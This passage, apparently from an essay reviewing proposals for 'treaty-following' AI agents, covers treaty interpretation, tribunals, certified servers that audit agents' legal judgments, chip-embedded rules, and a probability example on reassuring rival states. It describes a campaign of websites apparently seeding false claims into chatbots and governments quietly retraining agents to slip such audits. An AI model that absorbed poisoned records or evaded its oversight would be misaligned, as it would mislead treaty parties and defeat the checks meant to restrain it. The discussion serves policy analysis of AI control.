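Someone also has to interpret the treaty. Agents could apply the rules lawyers already use, from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. These start from the ordinary meaning of the words, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and consider how the parties have applied the treaty since. But each government would want its agents to choose the defensible reading that suits it best, so agents on opposite sides might follow different interpretations of the same clause.

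Evidence of how countries have applied a treaty is also easy to fake. In 2025, researchers found that a network of websites called Pravda was publishing up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence what chatbots learn. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated its false claims at least a third of the time. A similar campaign could give agents a false record of what the parties had accepted.

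The alternative is a tribunal named in the treaty, whose rulings all the agents would follow. It could decide hypothetical cases in advance, which would be useful when agents act too fast for anyone to consult a judge. But a powerful state could disable the tribunal, as the United States did to the WTO's appeal court by blocking new judges, so the treaty would have to specify what agents should do if the tribunal had no judges.

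None of this helps if a government can quietly retrain its agents, the objection Andy Hall raised to Anthropic's constitution for Claude. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests making agents connect regularly to a certified server that would audit their legal judgments. A government could disconnect them, but its rivals would notice. Treaty-following agents are therefore better at slowing a government down than at stopping it, because a leader who wanted to trample a rival would first have to order the retraining, which takes time and involves people who might object or talk.

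### How much reassurance is enough?

Patell and Guest concede that nothing they propose would fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and that Washington wanted to use it. But they argue that a real rival may well be less certain. It might doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will gain it, or that Washington would use it to destroy anyone. It may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise only has to hold until then.

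In the earlier figures, the rival loses 4 from war and 20 from being trampled, so it attacks only if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 20 percent. Suppose it puts the chance that a decisive advantage is possible at 70 percent, the chance that the United States will get it at 80 percent, and the chance that the United States would then use it at 50 percent. Multiplying these gives a 28 percent chance of being trampled, so the rival attacks. If a mixture of deposits, oversight and locks reduces the last figure to 30 percent, the product falls to about 17 percent and the rival waits, even though it still thinks there is a substantial chance that the promise is worthless.

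This is the best argument in the paper, but the same reasoning shows how an attempt to reassure a rival could provoke an attack. An announcement about special controls on AI weapons might persuade the rival that such weapons are close. If the rival raised its estimate of the chance that a decisive advantage is possible from 70 to 90 percent, the total would rise back to about 22 percent, and it would attack after all. Patell and Guest see this risk in several of their own proposals, including new rules for secret weapons programmes, though they expect the reassurance to outweigh it.

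### Locking in the wrong rule

An unbreakable promise is dangerous if it is a bad one. The technology that could make all future AI systems respect other countries' sovereignty could just as well make them serve one party or one man.

Even a rule to respect sovereignty is less simple than it looks. If American AI could never act against another government, it couldn't help defend an ally from invasion or stop a massacre. If the rule made an exception for defending allies, a later president could use it as an excuse. Patell and Guest note that the United States partly justified its 2025 strikes on Iran as the defence of another nation, and that a government could justify trampling other states in the same way. Rivals who know that a state can bind itself may also threaten it to extract promises that go far beyond restraint.

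To guard against abusive rules, Aarne and Petrie would require every major power in the agreement to sign any change to the rules in the chips. Each version would also expire, perhaps after three months, so that everyone had to install the latest one. If the powers couldn't agree on a new version, a majority could extend the old one so that the chips didn't shut down. No country could loosen the rules alone, but any major power, including the leader, could stop the others from tightening them.
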